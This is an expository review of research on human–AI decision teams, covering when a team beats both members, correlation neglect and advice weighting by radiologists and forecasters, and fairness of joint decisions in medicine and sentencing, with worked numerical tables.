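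Both AIs were wrong about 4 of the 15 images, and people alone were wrong about 4.5 on average. Teams with the ordinary AI made 3.7 errors, and teams with the specialised AI made 2.2. Both kinds of team were therefore complementary, but the improvement over the AI alone was six times as large with the specialised AI.

This is because the average participant, working alone, recognised only 1 of the 4 images that the ordinary AI had missed, but 3.7 of the 4 that the specialised AI had missed. In the joint decisions, people realised 58% of this inherent potential with the ordinary AI and 89% with the specialised one. The collaborative effect was negative in both groups. With the specialised AI, people gave up about 1.5 of its right answers on balance.

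People may have done so well here because the AI's mistakes were easy to see. Someone who recognises a dog in a picture knows at once that "car" is wrong, but a wrong house price is harder to spot.

The specialised AI was also less accurate on the full set of test images, where it was wrong 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the ordinary AI. The researchers chose the 15 images so that both AIs had the same score on them. The experiment therefore shows that people can correct an AI whose mistakes differ from their own, but a company that switched to such an AI might lose part of the gain because the AI is less accurate.

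### Reminding people what the model lacks

The participants in Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment had to work out for themselves how to use the photo. Holstein and colleagues tested whether reminders would help. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses in one town. Participants saw eight facts about each house and the prediction of a model that used only five of them. The model lacked the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. These three facts would have raised the model's prediction for half of the houses and lowered it for the other half, so nobody could succeed by always predicting a higher price than the model.

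Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 houses but got no feedback on the other 12. A control group got no reminders. A second group read one note at the start listing the three missing facts. The remaining participants read the note and also saw the missing facts highlighted for every house.

On the 12 houses without feedback, participants' predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the actual price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 without reminders, $15,560 with the single note and $20,226 with constant reminders. The reminders did not significantly improve accuracy over the control group.

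Reminders did change how people made their predictions. Without constant reminders, participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online often relied less on the model. One of them said the model's missing information was a reason to disregard it completely. With constant reminders, this group's predictions much more closely matched a combination of the model's prediction and the facts it lacked.

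The single note made the 492 less experienced participants slightly less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to correct for what was missing. Constant reminders, which showed which facts to consider each time, did not have this effect.

The task may have been too easy for reminders to matter much. Participants had only eight facts to consider and got immediate feedback on the first 12 houses, so most found out for themselves what the model was missing. When they described their method, 80% mentioned at least one of the three facts. A child welfare worker may have hundreds of facts to consider and no immediate feedback, so reminders could be more useful there.

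Holstein and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model and the team, but not of people alone. Their participants had eight facts and the model had five, so people might have beaten the model without its help. The $17,841 therefore shows that people improved on the model's predictions, but not whether they needed the model, so the study can't establish complementarity.

### Radiologists with an AI and a medical history

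The experiment with 227 radiologists, mentioned earlier, provides the most detailed evidence on how experts combine advice with their own knowledge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked separately whether radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks and whether they combine it well with the AI's output.

The radiologists always saw a patient's chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI used only the X-ray. For each possible finding, such as cloudy patches in the lungs, the radiologists moved a slider to give a probability and then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

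To score the answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess each of the 324 patients, and counted a finding as present if the average of the specialists' probability estimates was above 50%. A radiologist's error was the difference between their own probability estimate and 100% if the finding was present, or 0% if it was absent. The average error was 22 percentage points.

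The clinical history reduced this error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful private information. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' verdict. The researchers measured the radiologists, the AI and the team, and the team was not complementary because it did no better than the radiologists alone.

Combining the radiologists' judgments with the AI's could have improved accuracy. The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Given one patient with the finding and one without, the AI gave the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A formula that combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's would have done so 88% of the time.

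The average effect was nearly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's advice helped when it gave a finding a probability below 20% and did harm when it was unsure. A perfect reasoner can't do worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in using the advice. They probably weren't being lazy, since they spent 4% longer on patients when they had the AI's help.

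Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the specialists' opinion with several other standards, including one that left out ambiguous cases. This matters because the specialists could be wrong about a patient, and because they had seen the clinical history, which puts an AI that sees only the X-ray at a disadvantage. A more serious concern is that the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of the AI's output beforehand. Months of daily use might teach them when to follow it.

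### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's probability is based on the same X-ray the radiologist sees, so it partly reflects things the radiologist has already noticed. Treating it as independent evidence, which is called *correlation neglect*, can make people too confident or even lead them to change their minds in the wrong direction.

In an invented example that shows both effects, 40 of 200 patients have pneumonia, so the base rate is 20%. Fifty patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and 30 of them have pneumonia, so a doctor who sees the shadow gives a probability of 60%. The AI detects the shadow and a fine texture that the doctor can't see. Of these 50 patients, it gives 80% to the 25 whose texture looks worrying, 20 of whom are ill, and 40% to the 25 whose texture looks harmless, 10 of whom are ill.

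| Texture | Doctor alone | AI | Correct answer | If the doctor counts the shadow twice | With the radiologists' estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 60% | 80% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| Harmless | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

The AI's answer is correct in both rows, because in this example the AI has used everything the doctor knows. Now suppose the doctor treats the AI's 40% as independent evidence. The base rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 40% to odds of 2 to 3, which are 2⅔ times as high. The doctor multiplies their original odds of 3 to 2 by 2⅔ and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

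The doctor should have lowered their estimate to 40%. The AI's 40% is above the base rate for all patients but below the rate for patients with this shadow, so a doctor who compares it with the base rate will mistakenly treat it as evidence of higher risk.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the two sources. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, their best-fitting model is roughly

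L(answer) = 0.26 × [L(AI) − L(base rate)] + 0.88 × L(own reading),

where L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The bracket is the evidence in the AI's probability if none of it overlaps with what the radiologist has seen. For a perfect reasoner with truly independent evidence, both weights would be 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, so they made too little use of it while also ignoring the overlap. The last column of the table applies these weights to the example. The doctor moves too little in the first row and in the wrong direction in the second.

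The model describes how radiologists behaved, and their reasons may differ; some may have misunderstood how the AI worked. But the data fit this model much better than two alternatives in which radiologists take the overlap into account. For example, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

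Correlation neglect also helps explain why the average effect was close to zero. In 25% of readings, treating the AI as independent evidence moves the reader's estimate in the right direction and not too far, and the AI's advice reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In another 52%, it moves the estimate in the right direction but can move it too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22%, it moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Across all readings, these changes nearly cancel out.

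A person's private information can also overlap with the model's inputs. In Holstein and colleagues' study, the type of heating predicted a house's price well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point because the model had already captured most of its effect through related facts. Participants who lowered their predictions for poor heating could therefore have counted the same disadvantage twice. The researchers found no sign of this, but 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, so participants could easily learn that it made little difference. Double counting is harder to avoid outside the laboratory, because nobody can calculate how much of an unrecorded fact's effect the model already includes.

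A language model's answer can overlap further with a person's if the person's answer influences it, as seems to have happened in Everett and colleagues' study of clinicians. A doctor who takes such a model's agreement as confirmation may be counting their own opinion twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect mathematically.

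### Giving every piece of advice the same weight

Even when people's information doesn't overlap with the model's, they often fail to adjust their reliance on the model to what they know. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) calls this *naïve advice weighting*. People average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information.

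Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 lamps and 100 mugs. The manager has no extra information about lamps and guesses 80, but knows that a festival next door will bring in people who buy mugs and guesses 160. The shop then sells 100 lamps and 160 mugs. A manager who always averages the two forecasts would have predicted 90 lamps and 130 mugs, relying too little on the algorithm for lamps and too much for mugs. Trusting the algorithm more, or less, for both products would improve one forecast and worsen the other.

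The midpoints are off by 20 on average, compared with 30 for the algorithm and 10 for the manager alone. This pattern underlies Donahue and colleagues' theorem that a constant weight rules out complementarity unless the errors of the two forecasts cancel out.

Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to forecast demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's forecasts. The participants tended towards naïve advice weighting, which increased their error by 20% to 61%. In another experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm had used, but not how it had used them, reduced the error by 25%. In a further experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced the error by 34%. Following that advice, the shop manager would start from 100 for both products, leave the lamp forecast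 alone and add 60 mugs for the festival.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the same approach in theory. It proves, for simple mathematical models, that when human judgement contains random error, it is better to ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know than for a complete forecast. A complete forecast brings in mistakes, such as the manager's guess of 80 lamps, about things the algorithm already handles well.

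The approach still depends on knowing what the algorithm has taken into account. If its data include sales from earlier festivals, its forecast of 100 mugs may already reflect the extra customers, and adding 60 would count them twice. This may be why information about the algorithm's inputs helped. Holstein and colleagues' reminders contained similar information but had no significant benefit, perhaps because people had already learned most of what they needed from feedback on the practice houses.

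The reductions of 25% and 34% come from comparing different ways of presenting an algorithm to people. They show that presentation matters, but don't establish whether the improved teams beat both the people alone and the algorithm alone.

### Why more trust is not enough

People can over-rely and under-rely on a model's advice at the same time if they can't tell good advice from bad, though the two are often treated as opposite problems, one calling for less trust and the other for more. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and the AI is right about 70 of them. The table shows what happens if the doctor follows the AI in different ways.

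| How the doctor follows the AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time, at random | 42 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 54 |
| 90% of the time, at random | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 66 |
| Always | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
| 60% of the time, selectively | 56 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 82 |

Following the AI at random is another case of constant weighting, so even with complete trust the doctor can't make more correct decisions than the AI's own 70. The selective doctor follows the AI as often as the doctor in the first row but makes 28 more correct decisions. A hospital that records only how often its doctors accept advice couldn't distinguish between these two doctors.

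Correlation neglect can make extra trust in the AI harmful. In the pneumonia example, a doctor with the radiologists' estimated weights moves from 60% to 65%, although the correct answer is 40%. If the doctor gave the AI's evidence full weight but still counted the shadow twice, the answer would be 80%. Because low trust limits the damage from double counting, training that corrected only the low trust could make some diagnoses worse.

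In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people gave AI advice too little weight mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement, and less because they doubted the AI. They cite a 2026 paper by Daniel Martin that similarly found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI's help. If overconfidence is the main cause, showing people how often they are wrong, and on which cases, may improve their use of advice more than further evidence that the AI is accurate.

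## Must a team that beats both members leave someone worse off?

A team that beats both members doesn't have to leave anyone worse off than with the human alone, but in practice some types of case usually are. In the model of Donahue and colleagues, such a team can't improve on the human for every type of case. This result assumes that the team never beats both members within a single type, and it can fail when the human has private information. If the team always followed the better member for each type, no type would be worse off, but real teams choose less well.

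### Why some case type doesn't gain

A team has *fairness of benefit* if every case type has lower loss with the team than with the human alone. Donahue and colleagues' Lemma 8 states that a team with fairness of benefit can't be complementary. The proof is short:

1. Within a case type, the team's loss lies between the human's and the algorithm's. The team can therefore beat the human on a type only if the algorithm beats the human there too.
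2. If every type gains, the algorithm must be better than the human on every type.
3. As shown earlier, a team can't beat an algorithm that is better than the human on every type.

A complementary team must therefore have at least one case type on which the human is better than the algorithm. On that type, the team does worse than the human unless it follows the human every time.

The doctors in Scenario 3, who grade disease severity, are an example. The last row of the table adds a team that always follows the better member.

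| Who decides | Loss on type 1 | Loss on type 2 | Average | Difference between types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Team in Scenario 3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Team that always follows the better member | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.15 |

In Scenario 3, adding the algorithm reduces the loss on type 1 from 1.15 to 0.44 but raises it on type 2 from 0.35 to 0.46. The loss on type 2 rises because the team gives the algorithm a weight of 0.25 on patients whom the doctors would grade better alone. In the last row, the loss on type 1 falls even further and the loss on type 2 stays at 0.35, so the team beats both members and neither type is worse off than with the doctors alone.

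In their introduction, Donahue and colleagues write that at least one group does worse with a complementary team than with the human alone, but their proof shows only that at least one group does no better. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) similarly finds that a human who delegates optimally, choosing the better decider in each category of cases, never does worse than either decider alone.

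Donahue and colleagues consider perfect choice unrealistic, so some harm is likely in practice, but the harm shrinks as the choice improves. If the doctors had a weight of 0.95 on type 2, that type's loss would rise by only 0.02.

In the model, if every type does better with the team than with the human alone, every type does at least as well with the algorithm alone as with the team. Requiring this fairness of benefit therefore favours automation, unless there are other reasons to keep a human involved, such as the law. Donahue and colleagues suggest that some organisations may still put fairness of benefit first, while those that choose complementarity could find other ways to support the groups that lose.

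Results for a court-review tool come close to this pattern. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports accuracy on seven legal requirements for judgments against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers were more accurate with the tool than without it on all seven, but the tool alone was more accurate than assisted reviewers on six. The simple averages were 93.7% for the tool alone, 92.7% for assisted reviewers and 88.4% for unassisted reviewers. On the seventh requirement, checking whether the request matched the complaint, assisted reviewers scored 93%, the tool 91% and unassisted reviewers 90%. If each requirement counts as one case type, this last result cannot occur under the model.

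### The gap between the best and worst served

The *loss gap* is the difference in loss between the worst-served and best-served case types. The last column of the Scenario 3 table shows it for each arrangement. The team's gap is much smaller than the doctor's or the algorithm's, so a team can achieve complementarity with nearly equal losses across case types.

However, the members themselves can't both serve all types equally well. Write G_H and G_A for the loss gaps of the human and the algorithm, and suppose that the algorithm is better on average. Lemma 9 states that every complementary team satisfies

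A − T + (H − A) · w̄ < G_H + G_A,

where w̄ is again the average weight on the human. The left side is the team's gain over the algorithm plus the cost of relying on the weaker member. It equals the covariance in the earlier condition for complementarity, which can't be large if both members' losses hardly vary.

In Scenario 3, the left side is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175 and the right side is 1.40, so the bound is very loose. A standard inequality for covariances tightens the bound to a quarter of that, 0.35. The team that always follows the better member reaches 0.35 exactly. If the two members' gaps added up to only 0.04, no team could beat the algorithm by more than 0.01.

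Because the limit applies to the sum, one member can be equally accurate on both types. Suppose the algorithm had a loss of 0.50 on each type and the doctor still had 1.15 and 0.35. A team that followed the better member on each type would average 0.425 and beat both. Requiring algorithms to be equally accurate for everyone therefore wouldn't rule out complementarity, but all the unevenness would have to come from the human.

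Lemma 10 concerns the two types on which the team has its highest and lowest loss. If the human is at least as good as the algorithm on one of them, and the algorithm is at least as good as the human on the other, the team's gap can't exceed the larger of its members' gaps.

Suppose the algorithm is the worse member on the type where the team does worst and the better member on the type where the team does best. The team's loss is then no higher than the algorithm's on the first type and no lower on the second, so the team's gap is no larger than the algorithm's. If the roles are reversed, the same argument applies to the human's gap.

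The guarantee can fail when one member is better on both extreme types, as in this example from Donahue and colleagues with three equally common types:

| | Human | Algorithm | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Type 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Type 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average loss | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Loss gap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.845 |

The team has the lowest average loss but the widest gap between the type it serves worst (type 1) and the type it serves best (type 2). The algorithm does better than the human on both of these types, though the paper's text reverses this. Compared with the algorithm alone, the team improves only on type 3. That lowers the average but not the gap, because type 3 is neither the best nor the worst served. The gap widens because the team's loss is 0.045 higher than the algorithm's on type 1 and only 0.03 higher on type 2.

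An increase from 0.83 to 0.845 hardly matters, but larger ones are possible. Suppose three types make up 10%, 30% and 60% of cases. The human errs on 50%, 50% and 20% of them, and the algorithm on 30%, 5% and 35%. A team that follows the algorithm only on the second type errs on 50%, 5% and 20%. Its average error rate is 18.5%, lower than the human's 32% and the algorithm's 25.5%. But the gap between its highest and lowest error rates is 45 percentage points, compared with 30 for each member. No type has a higher error rate than with the human alone, so a wider gap doesn't always leave someone worse off.

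Donahue and colleagues suggest that developers use Lemma 10 to ensure that a team won't increase unfairness. This is hard to do because which types the team serves best and worst depends on how people use the algorithm, which a developer may not know in advance. The guarantee also compares the team's gap in error rates only with that of the more uneven member. If a human errs on 40% of one type and 30% of another, and an algorithm errs on 70% and 10%, a team halfway between them errs on 55% and 20%. Its gap of 35 points is smaller than the algorithm's 60 but much larger than the human's 10.

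### Case types are not groups of people

These results are about case types, not directly about protected groups such as women or ethnic minorities. A case type can be very narrow. In a later summary of the paper, Kate Donahue gives the example of women in their late twenties with diabetes whose scans came from one machine. Most protected groups include many case types, and a group can gain even if one of its types loses.

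Suppose that 60% of the patients in group X and 40% of those in group Y belong to type 1 in Scenario 3, and the rest to type 2:

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Group Y | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Both groups do better with the team than with the doctor, even though most patients in group Y are of type 2, the type that does worse. With these figures, any group gains if more than about 14% of its patients are of type 1. A group with a smaller share would lose, as might happen if type 2 were a disease that mainly affects one ethnic group. A hospital can't infer from Lemma 8 which groups will gain, so it has to measure the loss for each group.

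Fairness of benefit also becomes harder to satisfy as the types get narrower, because a type on which the human makes no errors can't improve. If every patient were a separate type, fairness of benefit would require the doctor to have been wrong about every patient.

### When the team knows more than the algorithm

The first step of the proof fails if a team can beat both of its members within a case type, which private information makes possible. Suppose a doctor follows an algorithm unless a patient mentions something decisive that isn't in the record, such as taking blood thinners. This happens with 4 in every 100 patients of type 1 and 8 in every 100 of type 2. The algorithm is wrong about all of these patients and the doctor is right. The table shows errors per 100 patients.

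| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Type 2 | 10 | 15 | 7 |

If the types are equally common, the team errs on 6.5% of patients, compared with 15% for the doctor and 12.5% for the algorithm, so it is complementary. Both types of patient also do better than with the doctor alone. On type 2, the team beats the doctor even though the algorithm is worse than the doctor, which should be impossible according to the proof.

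Lemma 8 applies again if we split the types by whether the patient mentioned something decisive. The patients who did can't gain, because the doctor was already right about them, but they don't lose either. The remaining patients of both types gain. The conflict between complementarity and fairness of benefit does no harm here, because the doctor knows from the private information when to overrule the algorithm.

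A team can also do better than both members by combining two incomplete sets of evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each see some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. A person who weighs both sets of clues correctly is more accurate than either party alone, unless one party already has all of the other's clues. If each is right 84% of the time, the paper's formula gives the team an accuracy of 92% when they share no clues and 88% when they share half.

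Real people get much less out of such evidence. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers that people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two language models. People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. With GPT-4o, the team was right 85.1% of the time and the AI alone 88.4%. With a weaker model, the team scored 79.5% and the AI alone 78.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

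Even a perfectly rational person may struggle to use an AI's forecast well if they don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder prove that any new information in the forecast can improve the person's if the person knows the AI's quality. If the person is uncertain of that quality and their errors are positively correlated with the AI's, improvement is guaranteed only when the AI's signal is strong enough and the person's is weak enough. Byun and Wilder also found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated in data from forecasting and social science. Private information can therefore remove the conflict in theory, but a hospital can't assume that it will.

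### Worse off than with whom?

Fairness of benefit takes the human alone as the baseline. This makes sense when an organisation is adding an algorithm to existing human decisions, because people can reasonably ask why a new system should serve them worse than the old one. When the algorithm already decides alone, it is the more natural baseline. Donahue and colleagues note that a complementary team can't improve on the algorithm for every type either.

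Who is worse off with the team depends on whether it is compared with the doctor or the algorithm. In Scenario 3, patients of type 2 are better off with the doctor alone, while patients of type 1 are better off with the algorithm alone, at 0.20 instead of 0.44. At group level, the team does slightly worse than the algorithm for group X but clearly better than the doctor for both groups.

Requiring that nobody do worse than under the doctors alone can also preserve an unfair advantage. The doctors' loss on type 2 was less than a third of their loss on type 1. If type 2 patients were mostly wealthy and type 1 patients mostly poor, this rule could block a team that raised the loss on type 2 by 0.11 and lowered the loss on type 1 by 0.71. Such a team might well be fairer, even though it leaves some people worse off.

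Others apply the baseline to single decisions. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) say that a system causes *counterfactual harm* when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. In the spinal X-ray study, where the team beat both members, the orthopaedists corrected 48 wrong readings after seeing the AI's answer but also changed 21 right ones to wrong, so some patients got a worse reading even though the team did better on average.

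Straitouri and colleagues study systems that give a person a shortlist of answers and require them to choose from it. A short list can prevent many errors, but it can also cause counterfactual harm by leaving out the right answer that the person would have given without the system. A list of every possible answer avoids this harm but provides no help. Data from two human-subject studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm.

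Their method lets designers limit the rate of harm before anyone uses the system. It assumes that a person who would pick the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. The estimated harm is then the share of cases in which people are right alone but the right answer is missing from the list. Nobody can verify this assumption, because the same person can't make the same decision with both lists. A weaker, testable assumption gives only a range for the average harm.

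*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) sets a similar requirement for shortlists that a person and an AI draw up together. The AI should, with high probability, keep the right answer if it is on the person's list and add it if it isn't. Such limits apply on average, so the remaining harm could still fall mostly on one group unless designers also check each group separately.

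### Equal losses and unequal harm

A smaller loss gap can leave both types worse off. In Scenario 3, the team has a gap of 0.02, while the team that always follows the better member has a gap of 0.15 but a lower loss for both types. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise *levelling down*, which means making groups more equal by making the better-off groups worse off. They propose minimum standards instead. If no type's loss could exceed 0.40, only the team with the wider gap would pass, of these two.

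*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses another alternative, the *minimax* approach, which means making the outcome for the worst-off group as good as possible. In Scenario 3, it also favours the team that always follows the better member. In the example with three types, it favours the algorithm alone, whose highest loss is 0.85, over the complementary team, whose highest is 0.895.

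Equal losses can also hide different kinds of error. Suppose that a court handles 100 defendants from each of two groups, first with a judge alone and then with a judge and an algorithm:

| | Jailed but would have returned | Released but missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, judge alone | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Group A, team | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Group B, judge alone | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Group B, team | 2 | 8 | 10 |

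Total errors fall equally for both groups, and the loss gap is zero. Yet the court now needlessly jails more people from group A than before, and four times as many as from group B. The court may care about both kinds of error, but needless jailing is far worse for a defendant.

Donahue and colleagues' results apply to any loss that is never negative, if their assumptions hold. The court could therefore count a needless jailing as five errors. Group A's weighted loss would then rise from 39 to 42, while group B's would fall from 39 to 18. This weighting makes the harm visible, but the court still has to decide how bad each error is, and defendants, victims and taxpayers may disagree.

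Some researchers measure what people receive instead of how often the decision is wrong. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) defines a group's benefit as the share of its members who get a favourable outcome, such as a loan. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) argues that unequal benefits can be fair when there are moral reasons for some people to receive more than others, and that groups should be compared only among people to whom those reasons apply equally. A court might decide that what matters is whether a defendant would have returned for trial. If 80 of the 100 defendants in each group would have returned, the team needlessly jails 10% of those defendants in group A and 2.5% in group B.

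## How can a fair algorithm lead to unfair joint decisions?

An algorithm that treats two groups equally can still lead to unequal decisions, because people choose when to follow it. They may take its advice more often for one group, or rely on mistaken beliefs about a characteristic that the algorithm leaves out. They may also know more about some people than about others. But human judgement can also correct an algorithm's bias, so testing the algorithm alone doesn't show whether the joint decisions will be fair.

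### Following the advice for one group only

*Selective compliance* means following an algorithm's recommendations more often for some people or groups than for others. Suppose a court sentences two groups, each with 100 defendants who would not reoffend. A judge working alone gives short sentences to 50 of these defendants in group 1 and 40 in group 2. The table shows what happens when the court introduces one of two tools. The generous tool recommends short sentences for 60 of the 100 in each group, and the cautious tool recommends them for 45. Each cell gives the number of short sentences in group 1, then group 2.

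| The judge follows the tool for | Generous tool | Gap | Cautious tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 50 / 40 | 10 | 50 / 40 | 10 |
| group 1 only | 60 / 40 | 20 | 45 / 40 | 5 |
| group 2 only | 50 / 60 | 10 | 50 / 45 | 5 |
| everyone | 60 / 60 | 0 | 45 / 45 | 0 |

Both tools treat the groups equally, but the gap doubles if the judge always follows the generous tool for group 1 and always overrides it for group 2. The gap also widens, to 15, if the judge follows the generous tool 90% of the time for group 1 and 20% of the time for group 2, which gives about 59 short sentences to group 1 and 44 to group 2. The cautious tool can't widen the gap, whichever group the judge follows it for.

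### Algorithms that stay fair however people use them

*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) calls an algorithm *compliance-robustly fair* if the joint decisions are never less fair than the human's own, whichever of its recommendations the human follows. No algorithm can guarantee an improvement in fairness, because a human who ignores every recommendation makes the same decisions as before.

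They measure fairness mainly by *equality of opportunity*, which requires deserving people to have the same chance of a favourable decision in both groups. In the court example, the deserving people are those who would not reoffend. Let πᴴ(x, g) be the probability that the human alone gives a favourable decision to someone in group g with the recorded profile x, and let πᴬ(x, g) be the same probability for the algorithm. The gap α(π) is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, counting only deserving people. If the human favours group 1 overall, the algorithm is compliance-robustly fair exactly when

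- α(πᴬ) ≤ α(πᴴ),
- πᴬ(x, 1) ≤ πᴴ(x, 1) for every profile x, and
- πᴬ(x, 2) ≥ πᴴ(x, 2) for every profile x.

If the algorithm were more generous than the human to some profile in group 1, or harsher to some profile in group 2, the human could widen the gap by following it only in those cases. If there are no such profiles, following the algorithm can only lower group 1's rate or raise group 2's. The condition on α keeps group 2 from ending up ahead by more than the original gap. The result also holds for people who follow the algorithm at random or take a weighted average of its judgement and their own.

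### What the guarantee costs

A compliance-robust tool has to leave some of the judges' mistakes uncorrected. If judges are too harsh on some people in group 1 or too lenient with some in group 2, the tool can't recommend correcting this, because a judge might accept the correction for those people only.

In the court example, a judge who follows the tool for everyone gives short sentences to 60 deserving people per group with the generous tool, but 45 with the cautious one. If the generous tool is no more lenient with people who do reoffend, the guarantee means 15 fewer correct decisions per group. It also leaves group 1 worse off than with the judge alone, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. If the judge follows the generous tool only for group 1, the gap between the groups doubles, but nobody is worse off than with the judge alone.

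Ge and colleagues prove that a compliance-robust algorithm can still be more accurate than the human alone if the human isn't perfectly fair and makes mistakes that the algorithm can correct, namely being too lenient with some people in group 1 or too harsh on some in group 2. If the human already treats both groups equally, the only compliance-robust algorithm is one that copies the human's decisions, so it can't improve on them.

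It may be impossible for an algorithm to meet the other two requirements and also be fair in isolation. Suppose the most accurate rates of short sentences are 50% for group 1 and 41% for group 2, and the judge's rates are 50% and 40%. Any algorithm with equal rates for the two groups must be at least 4.5 percentage points off for one of them, so it will be less accurate than the judge. Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be better to give up fairness in isolation and keep the other two requirements.

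They tested the idea in a simulation based on 22,433 sentencing decisions in Virginia. From records before and after the state introduced a risk tool, they estimated how each judge would decide alone and when each would follow an algorithm. They then calculated how 170 judges would have decided with other algorithms. With the most accurate algorithm, 54% of the judges became less fair. With one designed to be fair in isolation, average fairness and accuracy improved, but 14% of judges became less fair and 27% became less accurate. With the compliance-robust algorithm, only 2 judges became less fair, both slightly.

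These percentages depend on the assumption that judges would follow a new algorithm in the same cases as the old one. The compliance-robust guarantee holds without that assumption but requires a good estimate of how the judge decides alone. Ge and colleagues used the same estimates to design the algorithm and to score it, so its near-perfect result partly follows from the theorem. If the estimated probabilities are off by up to 2 percentage points, the gap could grow by up to 8 percentage points.

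The method would also be hard to use in a real court. Each judge gets a different algorithm, so the recommendation for a defendant depends on which judge hears the case. Most such algorithms would also have to use race. An algorithm that ignores race gives the same recommendation to both groups, so its rate for every profile must lie between the judge's rates for the two groups. That is impossible if the judge favours group 2 for even one profile.

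### Leaving out gender or race

If a prediction leaves out a protected characteristic, two people with otherwise identical records get the same number, and an organisation that acts directly on that number treats them equally. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show that leaving the characteristic out can make decisions less fair when the person making the final decision knows each individual's group.

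In the model, the decision-maker forecasts an outcome and wrongly believes that the average outcomes of two groups with the same record differ by δ. The true difference, Δ, is smaller. A *group-blind* algorithm reports the average past outcome of everyone with that record, while a *group-aware* algorithm reports the average for the person's own group. The decision-maker then updates their beliefs rationally.

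In the simplest version of the model, the group-blind number can correct the decision-maker's belief about the overall average, but it contains no information about the difference between the groups, which stays at δ. With the group-aware number, the expected difference becomes

(1 − k)δ + kΔ, where k = nτ² / (2σ² + nτ²).

Here n is the number of past cases, σ² measures how much individual outcomes vary, and τ² measures how unsure the decision-maker was initially. As n grows, k approaches 1 and the decisions come closer to the true difference.

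Suppose a tutor forecasts exam scores for pupils with identical school records, and k is one half. The last column gives the average squared distance between the forecasts and the groups' true averages.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 62 | 58 | 4 | |
| Group-blind algorithm alone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Group-aware algorithm alone | 62 | 58 | 4 | 0 |
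| Tutor alone | 65 | 45 | 20 | 89 |
| Tutor with group-blind algorithm | 67.5 | 47.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Tutor with group-aware algorithm | 63.5 | 51.5 | 12 | 22 |

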